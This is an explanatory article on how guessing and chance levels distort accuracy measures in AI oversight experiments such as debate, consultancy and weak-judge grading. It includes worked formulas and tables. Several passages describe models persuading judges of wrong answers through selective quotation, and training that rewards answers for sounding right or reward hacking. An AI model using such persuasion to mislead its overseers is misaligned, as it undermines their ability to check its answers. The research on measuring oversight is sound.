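# Chance levels and guessing in fixed-option tests of AI oversight

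## What a fixed-option oversight experiment measures

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more or can do more than its supervisor. Developers train current language models partly on human ratings of their answers. These ratings help only while the rater can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Once a model knows more than the rater, training may reward answers for sounding right. Researchers have proposed several ways to help the supervisor and test them in experiments.

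Experimenters can score an overseer only if they know the right answers, so they use questions with known answers and keep those answers from the overseer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) set out a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts work with the model and try to match the experts. Later experimenters have often replaced the experts with an answer key and the non-experts with a weaker language model.

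The judge in these experiments is the person or model that decides which answer is right. The usual measure is raw accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. Most judges choose from a short list, so they would score well above zero on average even by guessing. The chance level is the expected accuracy of guessing uniformly at random, which is 1/m with m options.

### Debate, consultancy, probes and weak supervisors

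In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, which would give the model with the true answer an advantage even if the judge could not have found that answer alone.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for measuring the gain from debate. In consultancy, a single model or person, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter chooses the consultant's answer, which is right in half the runs and wrong in the other half. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human ratings, with an adviser who is as likely to mislead as to inform. The judge also starts with 50/50 odds, as in debate.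 With people as the experts, judges reached 84 percent accuracy after debates and 74 percent after consultancies.

In open consultancy the consultant argues for the answer it chose itself. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared this with assigned consultancy. Their consultants chose correctly on 88 percent of questions about an article that the judge could not see, 84 percent of text questions without an article, and 71 percent of questions with images. These are also the scores a judge would get in open consultancy by believing every consultant and checking nothing. On the text questions without an article, such a judge would score 84 percent, compared with 50 percent in assigned consultancy. The judges in the study came close to this behaviour, as they were about as easily convinced when the consultant had chosen the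 wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, for example to tell true statements from false ones, and involves no argument. An experimenter fits it on statements of known truth value and tests it on others. A weak supervisor is a less capable model or person whose labels train or grade a stronger model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes weak-to-strong supervision as a strong model learning from a weaker model's labels. Guessing matters in both cases because a probe that has learned nothing still gets half of a balanced true-or-false set right, and labels chosen by coin toss match the answer key on half of all two-option questions.

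### Three formats and their chance levels

The chance level is 50 percent when the judge picks one of two answers and 25 percent when the judge picks one of four. A raw accuracy of 45 percent is therefore well above chance on a four-option test but below chance on a two-option test. The usual correction subtracts the chance level from the raw accuracy and rescales the result.

In the accept-or-reject format the judge sees a single answer and rules on whether it is correct. This is closer to ordinary use, where a person reads one model's answer and decides whether to rely on it, an exchange that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats as a form of consultancy. The format also suits training, since a model can write its own answer and receive a reward when the judge accepts it. There are two possible verdicts, but it does not follow that an uninformed judge scores 50 percent. Suppose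 a share s of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share a of them without regard to their content. The expected accuracy is then

s·a + (1 − s)·(1 − a).

A judge who tosses a coin (a = 0.5) scores 50 percent whatever the value of s, and a judge who accepts everything scores s. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is right 90 percent of the time, so a rater who blindly accepts its answers is too.

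The chance level also depends on the metric. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on correct and on incorrect answers, so a judge who always gives the same verdict scores 50 percent. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for each class, that combine how often that verdict is right with how many cases of the class it catches. The values in this table are computed for judges who ignore the answers.

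| Share of answers correct | Judge's rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Accept everything | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 50% | Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | Accept everything | 90% | 50% | 0.47 |
| 90% | Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.40 |

Recent accept-or-reject experiments avoid raw accuracy for this reason. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports macro-F1 because accuracy would favour judges who default to one verdict. Its stronger models, working alone, solved between 60.5 and 73.7 percent of the problems. If those rates held for the solutions the judges saw, a judge who accepted everything would have been about 61 to 74 percent accurate. Macro-F1 removes most of that advantage, but it has no single chance level, as the table shows. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs that check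 the work of AI agents, rescales balanced accuracy so that any constant verdict scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

Training complicates the measurement because it changes the share of correct answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The trained model's accuracy started a little below 67 percent and peaked at about 75 percent in the debate runs. A judge that accepted every solution would therefore have appeared roughly eight points more accurate without changing its behaviour. Instead of accuracy, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between verdicts and the truth and is less sensitive to the balance of right and wrong answers.

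### How experimenters make two-option questions

Many question sets offer more than two answers per question, so experimenters remove some. QuALITY, the dataset behind much of the debate literature, is a reading-comprehension test with long texts and four possible answers to each question. Its annotators also marked the most tempting wrong answer, called the best distractor. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) paired the right answer with the best distractor and dropped the other two, much as Michael and colleagues had done. They kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and that fewer than half of the annotators limited to 45 seconds had answered correctly. For the trials with people, they also checked the pairs by hand and removed questions that made no sense with two options,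 such as those where one answer was "all of the above".

Models trained to be honest tend to concede when they have to defend something plainly false, which reveals the right answer to the judge. Khan and colleagues found that using the best distractor, a tempting wrong answer, also eased this problem, since a long story usually contains some passage that seems to support it.

In their 2024 study Kenton and colleagues followed a different general rule, pairing the right answer with a wrong answer drawn at random. They applied it across a collection of nine tasks, with 128 questions sampled from each, but several of the tasks needed their own treatment:

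- For QuALITY they reused the best-distractor pairs of Khan and colleagues.
- BoolQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, has only two answers to begin with.
- For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the options were two model-written programs, only one of which computed the right result.
- For PrOntoQA, a test of formal logic, they made the wrong option by negating statements in the correct chain of reasoning.

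The random rule thus applies to sets such as MMLU, which has questions on school and college subjects, and GPQA, which has very hard science questions.

A third approach is to write both options from scratch. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about.

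The chance level is 50 percent in all of these sets, but an unaided judge's score can differ a good deal between them. A wrong answer drawn at random may be so implausible that a judge with only a vague idea of the subject can dismiss it. A best distractor is meant to prevent this. Two sets with the same chance level can therefore leave very different room for improvement, so a debate score is hard to interpret without the score of a judge who saw only the question and the two answers. Sample size also matters because guessers' scores vary. By calculation, someone who guesses once on each of 128 two-option questions will score within about nine points of 50 percent in 95 runs out of 100.

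### The experiment of Khan and colleagues

Khan and colleagues created the gap between expert and judge by letting only the experts, mostly copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, read each science-fiction story. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Debates ran for three rounds, and both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time in each round. The expert model produced 16 candidates for every argument, and a second model, which like the judge had no access to the story, selected the most persuasive. Experts could quote from the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text word for word. The experimenters capped transcripts at 900 words in both debate and consultancy so that neither protocol gave the judge more to read.

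Their consultancy was of the assigned kind, with one run for the right answer and one for the wrong answer when a model judged. Model judges also saw each debate twice, with the answers in swapped positions, and human judges reported a degree of confidence along with their choice. The headline accuracies were these:

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
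| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | not tested |

Human and model judges both did better with debate than with consultancy. Debate also closed much of the gap between a model that had never seen the story and one that had read it. But the comparison rests on 47 questions, and the unaided human figure comes from a separate batch of 24, so the 28-point gain for people partly compares results on different questions. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for model judges on 400 questions, and every judge they tried again did better with debate than with consultancy.

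For the missing entry in the human column, Khan and colleagues cite the annotators of QuALITY, who scored 89 percent on the hard questions with the text in front of them. This figure is not directly comparable to the 88 percent for debate, because the annotators chose among four answers and the debate judges between two, which made a judge's random guess twice as likely to be right. Khan and colleagues treat 89 percent as a lower bound for people who can read the story, since they kept only questions that every untimed annotator got right.

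Later results have been more mixed. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues confirmed debate's advantage over assigned consultancy on a wider range of tasks. But debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In 2026 Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved on open consultancy for only three of five pairs of models. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy did not help. Among their model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent with debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, but the fall was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

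The experiment of Khan and colleagues is a convenient example because it reports the unaided score, the scores under both protocols and (for models) the score with full information, all on two-option questions. A judge who ignored every transcript and tossed a coin would expect 50 percent in every row of the table. The unaided model judges' 48 percent is consistent with guessing, since by calculation, one guess on each of 47 questions gives a score between 36 and 64 percent in about 95 runs out of 100. The 54 percent after consultancy is also close to 50, which is what a judge who believed every consultant would have scored too. Guessing alone is very unlikely to produce 76 or 88 percent. But a judge who learns the answers to some questions from a debate still has to guess on the rest and will get about half of those right, so guessing could account for part of these scores as well.

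## How guessing shrinks a measured gain

The simplest account of such scores is the know-or-guess model, which assumes that a judge either knows the answer to a question or picks uniformly at random among the options. Suppose the judge knows the answers to a share k of the questions. The judge gets all of these right and, by luck, a share 1/m of the rest. The expected raw accuracy p is therefore

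p = k + (1 − k)/m.

Solving for k gives chance-corrected accuracy:

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

With two options, the correction reduces to 2p − 1, which is twice the score's distance from 50 percent. In this model, knowing an answer just means picking it reliably, so a judge persuaded of the right answer by a good argument counts as knowing it.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, correcting for guessing lowers human judges' accuracy from 88 to 76 percent after debates and from 78 to 56 percent after consultancies. On this reading, people knew about three quarters of the answers after a debate. The correction increases debate's advantage over consultancy from 10 points to 20 for human judges and from 22 points to 44 for model judges. The unaided model judges' accuracy falls from 48 percent to −4 percent, which can happen when a judge knows nothing and guesses unluckily.

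### A computed example

When a judge learns the answers to another 1% of the questions, raw accuracy rises by only 1 − 1/m percentage points, where m is the number of options per question, because the judge was already guessing some of those answers correctly. The rise is three quarters of a point with four options and half a point with two.

Suppose a judge goes from knowing the answers to 20 percent of the questions to knowing 50 percent, perhaps because of a debate. In free response, the judge has to produce the answer and a blind guess almost never succeeds, so the score rises by the full 30 points. The table shows the same improvement in three formats. Its values are all computed, and the ± figures are 95 percent margins of error.

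| Format | Raw accuracy before and after | Questions required per group | Raw gain with 150 questions per group | Corrected gain with 150 questions per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | 20% → 50% | 36 | 30 ± 10.2 | 30 ± 10.2 |
| Four options | 40% → 62.5% | 74 | 22.5 ± 11.0 | 30 ± 14.7 |
| Two options | 60% → 75% | 150 | 15 ± 10.5 | 30 ± 20.9 |

The third column is for an experiment with two independent groups of questions, one judged without help and one with it. It gives the approximate size at which the experimenter has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The formula is

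n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two raw accuracies. The bracket, which measures the noise, barely differs between the formats: 0.41, 0.47 and 0.43. The squared gain in the denominator falls from 0.09 to 0.0225, a factor of four, and this is why the two-option experiment has to be about four times as large as the free-response one.

Correction brings all three gains back to 30 points but does not restore the lost precision. It multiplies the estimate and its standard error by the same number, 1/(1 − 1/m), so their ratio and the result of any significance test stay the same. With 150 questions per group, a corrected two-option gain has about twice the margin of error of a free-response gain of the same size. An experimenter who reports corrected gains therefore has to correct the error bars too, because changing a 15-point difference to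 30 points without widening its error bars makes the result look more precise than it is.

These sample sizes are large by the standards of studies with human judges. By the same formula, experimenters need about 220 independent judgments in each group to distinguish the human judges' 88 percent from their 78 percent. They can often use fewer by putting the same questions to judges under both protocols, since a question that is hard under one tends to be hard under the other. But this pairing does not remove the noise from guessing, because luck under one protocol is independent of luck under the other.

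### Experts and non-experts on GPQA

GPQA is a set of very hard science questions with four options each. In results published in 2023, people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65 percent. Skilled non-experts scored 34 percent, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Sandwiching needs roughly this gap between experts and non-experts.

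Corrected for guessing, the experts' 65 percent works out to 53 percent and the non-experts' 34 percent to 12 percent. The raw gap of 31 points therefore represents about 41 points of knowledge. On this model, the non-experts knew only about one in eight answers, although they got about a third right.

For a debate, an experimenter would normally cut each question to two options, as Kenton and colleagues did. Under the know-or-guess model, experts would then score about 77 percent and non-experts about 56 percent. A debate that raised non-experts to expert level would therefore add only about 21 points to their raw accuracy. One that raised them halfway would add about 10, which a small study could easily miss.

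### Correction for guessing in educational testing

The formula is much older than research on AI oversight. When multiple-choice tests came into wide use, critics objected that pupils could score by guessing, and that scores were higher than on comparable short-answer tests. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, recounts that testers responded with a procedure based on the know-or-guess assumption. With R right answers, W wrong answers and m options per question, the corrected score is

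R − W/(m − 1),

and questions left blank count for nothing. In one of Frary's examples, a pupil answers 25 questions right and 12 wrong on a 50-question test with five options, leaving 13 blank. The formula treats the 12 wrong answers as the unlucky part of 15 blind guesses, of which three succeeded, and subtracts three points to give 22.

If nobody leaves a blank, dividing this score by the number of questions gives chance-corrected accuracy. Most oversight experiments meet this condition because the judge has to choose an answer. Frary points out that the corrected scores are then just the raw scores rescaled, so they rank everyone in the same order. An experimenter can use the correction to estimate the size of a gain under the know-or-guess model, but it cannot change which of two protocols scored higher on the same questions.

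The order can change when questions differ in their number of options, because the correction then varies by question. *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction this way in a test of how well models interpret film, games and other audiovisual arts. Its single-answer questions have four to eight options. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong one scores −1/3 with four options and −1/7 with eight, so uniform guessing averages zero on every question. Random answers scored 0.02 percent on this measure, and human experts scored about 91 percent.

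Testers at first told pupils not to guess when unsure. Frary reports that the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that pupils who ignored this advice were likely to do better than equally able pupils who followed it, because many could rule out an option or two before guessing. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) endorsed scoring by the number of right answers, which discourages blanks and depends less on how well people judge their own uncertainty.

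### Partial knowledge

Davis's objection also applies to the know-or-guess model. *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (Lord, 1974) called the model's central assumption "usually totally implausible". People often know something about a question without knowing the answer, and the correction counts part of this partial knowledge as full knowledge of fewer questions.

Suppose a judge can always rule out two of four options but has no idea which of the other two is right. The judge scores 50 percent, which corrects to 33 percent, as if the judge knew a third of the answers and nothing about the rest. In fact the judge knows none of them. More generally, a judge who narrows m options down to r and then guesses has an expected chance-corrected accuracy of

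(m − r) / (r·(m − 1)).

With four options, the expected corrected score is 11 percent for someone who rules out one wrong option and guesses among the rest, 33 percent for ruling out two, and 100 percent for ruling out all three. Frary concludes that corrected scores do not estimate what people would score if they had to write the answers themselves, and for this reason calls "correction for guessing" a misnomer.

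Partial knowledge matters even more when an experimenter cuts four options to two. The same judge might be able to dismiss every wrong answer except the most tempting one. If the experimenter pairs the right answer with that one, the judge has to guess and scores 50 percent, which corrects to zero. If the experimenter picks the wrong answer at random, the judge can dismiss it two times out of three and scores 83 percent, which corrects to 67 percent. The same judge therefore appears to know none, a third or two thirds of the answers, depending on how the experimenter chose the options. The correction does not reconcile these figures because it adjusts for the number of options but not for how tempting they are.

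Options can also help a test-taker who could not have found the answer without them. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025), in *STEER-ME*, tested language models on microeconomics. They found that on profit-maximization problems, the models often tried each listed answer in the profit formula and chose the one that gave the highest profit. Every correct response they spot-checked from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, used this shortcut. When GPT-4o had to reason before seeing the options, its accuracy fell from 33.2 to 27.1 percent. With four options, correcting these scores for guessing gives 11 and 3 percent. The 11 percent is well below what GPT-4o would score if it could solve the problems, but it is not luck either, and the know-or-guess model has no third category for it.

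Some evidence from testing suggests that even answers people regard as guesses reflect partial knowledge. Frary describes several studies in which test takers went back to questions they had left blank and got more of them right than chance would predict. A large 1984 study found no such effect, although a later reanalysis disputed this for part of the study's data.

### The graded-evidence model

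The graded-evidence model, from signal detection theory, treats all knowledge as partial. The judge forms an impression of how likely each option is to be right and picks the one that seems most likely. These impressions vary randomly around an average that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual version assumes the impressions follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and d′ is the distance between the two averages in units of that standard deviation.

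With two options the judge is right whenever the impression from the right answer exceeds the one from the wrong answer. The difference between two independent impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

p = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For any number of options, Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, give the standard formula

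p = ∫ φ(x − d′) · Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx,

in which φ is the normal density. The first factor describes how likely the right answer is to produce an impression of strength x, and the second is the probability that all m − 1 wrong answers produce weaker ones. A judge with a d′ of zero has nothing but noise to go on and is right 1/m of the time. As Bradley and Massof note, chance performance comes out of the model itself, whereas many models in educational testing have to add a separate parameter for guessing.

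In the accept-or-reject format, the judge forms an impression of a single answer and accepts the answer if that impression is strong enough. If half the answers are correct and the judge sets an unbiased threshold, midway between the average impression strengths for correct and incorrect answers, the expected accuracy is Φ(d′/2). This is lower than the two-option accuracy for the same d′ because the judge has no second answer for comparison.

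The next table gives computed accuracies for three judges. The last column shows the four-option score that the know-or-guess model predicts from each judge's two-option score.

| d′ | Accept or reject | Two options | Four options | Four options, as the know-or-guess model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 39% | 46% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 55% | 64% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 82% | 88% |

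At a d′ of 1, the two models' predictions for the four-option score differ by about nine points because wrong answers affect the judge differently in each. In the know-or-guess model, extra wrong answers lower accuracy only on questions where the judge is guessing. In the graded-evidence model, an added wrong answer can look better than the right one on any question, including those where the judge would have chosen correctly between two options, so accuracy falls further than in the know-or-guess model as options are added.

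This also makes chance-corrected accuracy depend on the format. For the judge with a d′ of 1, the corrected accuracy is 52 percent with two options, 40 percent with four and 38 percent in the accept-or-reject format. A two-option debate study and an accept-or-reject study could report different corrected scores for judges of equal ability.

Gains are still smaller with two options than with four, but the ratio between them varies, whereas in the know-or-guess model it is always two thirds. When d′ rises from 0.5 to 1, the gain is about 12 points with two options and 16 with four, a ratio of roughly three quarters. When d′ rises from 1 to 2, the gains are about 16 and 27 points, and the ratio is closer to three fifths. By the same formula as before, detecting the first improvement requires about 220 two-option questions per group or about 150 four-option questions. Four options are still more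 efficient, but they save less than the half suggested by the earlier example.

For GPQA, the choice of model makes little difference to the predicted gap. If the graded-evidence model holds, experts who score 65 percent with four options would score about 82 percent with two, and non-experts would go from 34 to about 59 percent. The gap would be 23 points, compared with 21 under the know-or-guess model. Researchers can therefore use either model to estimate how much a gap will narrow in a two-option test. But the share of answers that people "know" is meaningful only if knowledge is all-or-none.

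### Bias in accept-or-reject judgments

Requiring the judge to be unbiased is a strong condition. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) discusses the same problem in memory research, where people often judge one item at a time, saying whether they have seen it before. In the paper's invented example, Tim and John each judge 1,000 items they have seen and 1,000 they have not. Tim recognizes 900 of the old items but also claims to have seen 500 of the new ones. John recognizes 800 and wrongly claims 150. Tim is therefore right 70 percent of the time and John 82.5 percent, and John scores higher on all the usual measures, including d′.

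But Tim might just be quicker to say yes. In the example, when he is asked to be as cautious as John, he makes 850 correct recognitions and only 100 false ones, which is better than John on both counts. His raw accuracy rises to 87.5 percent, though his memory hasn't changed. Judges who accept or reject a model's answers can also differ in how readily they say yes, and a debate might make a judge more cautious without making the judge any better at telling right answers from wrong.

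Brady and colleagues recommend asking which of two items the person has seen, because a general readiness to say yes then cannot favour either item. When a study must use single items, they recommend collecting graded judgments and plotting correct acceptances against false ones as the threshold for acceptance changes (the area under this curve is the AUROC). This is a reason to use two-option questions in oversight experiments, although such questions produce smaller measured gains.

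### Data that could separate the two models

A raw accuracy from one format fits both models equally well, because each has one free parameter, k or d′, that can match any score above chance. Telling the models apart requires a second measurement of the same judge, for example by testing it with both two and four options, using comparable wrong answers. For a judge with a d′ of 1, the models' predictions for the four-option score differ by nine points, but they are based on the two-option score, which is itself uncertain. By calculation, an experimenter would need about 660 questions in each format for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

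Asking for second choices is a test that needs fewer questions. Suppose a judge picks the wrong one of four options and then names a second choice. If the first answer was a blind guess, the second is a guess among the remaining three and is right a third of the time. In the graded-evidence model, the right answer tends to give a fairly strong impression even when another option gives a stronger one, so a judge with a d′ of 1 would get the second choice right about 55 percent of the time. Telling 55 percent from 33 takes about 40 wrong first answers, which such a judge would give in about 90 questions.

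Swets, Tanner and Birdsall ran this test in 1961 with people trying to detect a faint visual signal, and found that second choices were better than chance. Solomon (2007), in *Contrast discrimination*, repeated it with patterns flashed briefly in four positions on a screen. For faint patterns, two of the three observers he analysed gave results like those of 1961. The third, Solomon himself, made second choices that were consistent with all errors being unlucky guesses. He suggests that he may have ignored what he saw and made those choices more or less at random. Another attempt to replicate the 1961 result found better-than-chance second choices in only one of three observers.

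The simplest graded-evidence model doesn't fit the results well either. When signals are faint, it predicts more accurate second choices than people make. Following Swets and colleagues, Solomon considers a version in which stronger signals are also noisier. Estimates of d′ from the simple formula are therefore approximate even when knowledge is graded.

Research on memory is divided too. *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* reports that when people rank words or faces by how likely they are to have studied them, they behave as the graded-evidence model predicts. When people rate their confidence instead, in one-item or two-item tests, the results seem to fit a model with a few discrete states, such as remembering and guessing. The task may affect which model fits, so findings on perception or memory do not settle how a person or a language model weighs the arguments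 in a debate.

The second-choice test could be run on debate judges, but only with more than two options, because a judge who picks the wrong one of two has only the right one left. With four options, second choices that were right more than one time in three would show that the judge has partial knowledge and that chance-corrected accuracy is not a count of known answers. They would not show what form the partial knowledge takes. A judge who rules out two wrong options and guesses between the other two will always be right on the second try if the first guess is wrong, even without any graded impressions.

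## Scores at or below chance that do not come from guessing

A judge who guesses on two-option questions scores about 50 percent, but other behaviour produces the same score. A judge who always picks the first answer scores 50 percent if the right answer comes first half the time. So does a judge who believes every adviser, if the advisers are wrong half the time. A group of judges can also average 50 percent if half of them hold true beliefs about the subject and half hold false ones. None of these judges is guessing, so their scores corrected for guessing are a poor measure of what they know.

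### Believing the consultant

In assigned consultancy, where half the consultants are wrong, let f_c be the share of correct consultants that the judge follows and f_i the share of incorrect ones. The judge is right when following a correct consultant or rejecting an incorrect one, so

accuracy = (f_c + 1 − f_i)/2.

The two-option correction, 2p − 1, turns this into

chance-corrected accuracy = f_c − f_i.

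The corrected score therefore measures how well the judge tells correct consultants from incorrect ones, regardless of how trusting the judge is in general. It is zero for a judge who believes every consultant, believes none, or tosses a coin each time. Under the know-or-guess model, all three would count as guessing, though only the judge who tosses a coin is guessing.

In Khan and colleagues' study, model judges were right 54 percent of the time after consultancies, so they followed correct consultants 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. These computed examples show that very different judges could have the same accuracy.

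| Judge | Follows correct consultants (f_c) | Follows incorrect consultants (f_i) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 87% | 54% |
| Undecided | 54% | 46% | 54% |
| Distrustful | 20% | 12% | 54% |

To separate them, an experimenter also needs the overall rate at which the judge sides with the consultant, which Khan and colleagues call the win rate. They varied it by making consultants more persuasive, selecting each argument from more candidates or having the consultant revise it in response to a critique. The judge's accuracy fell as the win rate rose.

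Some of this fall in accuracy is unavoidable at high win rates. If w is the win rate, the average of f_c and f_i, then f_c equals w + accuracy − 0.5. Since f_c is at most 1, accuracy is at most 1.5 − w. A judge who sides with consultants 80 percent of the time can be right at most 70 percent of the time, and one who always sides with them is right exactly 50 percent of the time. Khan and colleagues added this last case as an extra point when they fitted lines to their results, so the lines approach 50 percent partly because of that point.

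But the limit does not explain the whole pattern. Accuracy would have stayed the same if extra persuasiveness had raised f_c and f_i equally, but incorrect consultants gained more from it than correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human ratings already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so they have more room to improve when arguing for wrong answers. In debate, by contrast, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate.

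The human judges' 78 percent after consultancies corresponds to a difference of 56 points between f_c and f_i, which is much larger. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every consultancy that a human judge got wrong. In 74 percent of these cases, the questioning had failed to draw out the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, who could quote selectively from a story the judge had never seen. In only 14 percent had the judge trusted the consultant blindly, without any plausible evidence.

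### When the consultant chooses the answer

If the consultant in open consultancy picks the right answer on a share q of the questions, the judge's expected accuracy becomes

accuracy = q·f_c + (1 − q)·(1 − f_i).

This reduces to the earlier formula when q is one half. Trusting the consultant improves the judge's score more when q is higher. The next table assumes that the consultant is right 84 percent of the time, as Kenton and colleagues' consultants were on text questions without an article, and that the judge follows consultants at the same rates in both protocols.

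| Judge | f_c | f_i | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Believes everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 84% |
| Somewhat discerning | 90% | 60% | 65% | 82% |
| More discerning | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 88% |

The somewhat discerning judge rejects 40 percent of the consultant's wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones. It scores lower in open consultancy than the judge who checks nothing, because right answers are so much more common that it loses more of them than it gains by catching errors. To beat simple deference, a judge's rejection rate for wrong answers has to be more than q/(1 − q) times its rejection rate for right ones, where q is the probability that the consultant is right. With a consultant who is right 84 percent of the time, it has to be more than five times as high.

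The judges in Kenton and colleagues' study followed right and wrong consultants about equally often, so f_c and f_i were close together. They did well when the consultant was right and badly when it was wrong, and most of their accuracy came from the consultant. If a judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, accepting right and wrong answers equally often means that training does not favor the right ones, even if most of the verdicts are correct.

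Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the same model would give on its own and a second argues for the alternative. Judges sided with the first debater less often than they had with consultants. They were a little less accurate when that debater was right and much more accurate when it was wrong, so the gap in accuracy between the two cases narrowed.

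Raw accuracy can hide this kind of improvement. In an invented example, adding an opponent lowers f_c from 90 to 85 percent and f_i from 90 to 60 percent, so the difference between them rises from zero to 25 points. If the first debater is right 84 percent of the time, the judge's accuracy rises only from 77 to 78 percent. If the first debater is right 71 percent of the time, as the consultants were on questions with images, accuracy rises from 67 to 72 percent.

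Assigned and open consultancy therefore test different things. Kenton and colleagues caution that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate can beat it partly because the judge no longer has to rely on such a consultant. Open consultancy is a tougher comparison, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *Confirmation bias* that neither they nor Kenton and colleagues found it easy to beat reliably. The researcher who introduced the protocol also intended the consultant to be trained to convince the judge, which would make it even harder to beat.

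Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer difficult two-option questions with the help of a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 percent of them. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and all of them could talk with it freely. Half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but did not improve accuracy overall. When a model is right on three questions out of four, a loss of one point on those questions would cancel a gain of three points on the rest.

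Deference can also look like successful teamwork. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and adopts the model's answer on the rest. If the model's accuracy is q on both kinds of question, the expected score is k + (1 − k)·q, which is the know-or-guess formula with q in place of 1/m. With two options per question, someone who knows a fifth of the answers and defers to a 75 percent accurate model has an expected score of 80 percent. That is higher than the model's own score and the 60 percent the person would expect from guessing on the rest, even though the person has not assessed any arguments.

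Recchia and colleagues think this strategy may explain some of the gains in the 2022 sandwiching experiment, where people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. In their reanalysis of its data on factual questions, participants who had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This is only suggestive, because people may have talked longer about questions they found harder.

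### Accepting and rejecting single answers

Trust can also inflate accuracy when a judge rules on one answer at a time, which is why Elasky and colleagues reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of accepted answers that really are correct, recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and F1 is

2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

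The score for "incorrect" works the same way with rejected answers. If a share s of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share a of them without regard to their content, then

macro-F1 = s·a/(s + a) + (1 − s)·(1 − a)/(2 − s − a).

The table gives computed values for a set in which 70 percent of the answers are correct.

| Share accepted, regardless of content | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
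| 100% | 70% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.47 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.50 |
| 50% (coin tosses) | 50% | 0.48 |
| 0% | 30% | 0.23 |

Accuracy is highest for the judge who accepts everything, whereas macro-F1 is highest for the one whose acceptance rate equals s, the share of correct answers. That maximum is 0.50 whatever the value of s. On a large sample, a macro-F1 clearly above 0.50 therefore shows that the judge can tell right answers from wrong to some extent.

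A gain in macro-F1 is hard to interpret. A judge who switches from accepting every answer to accepting a random 70 percent gains 9 points without getting any better at spotting errors. An experimenter has to check whether the judge has improved or has just become more reluctant to accept answers.

Elasky and colleagues measured the gains from adding a critic to open consultancy, their baseline, in which one model wrote a solution and argued for it. In their debates, the critic then agreed or disagreed. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

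| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
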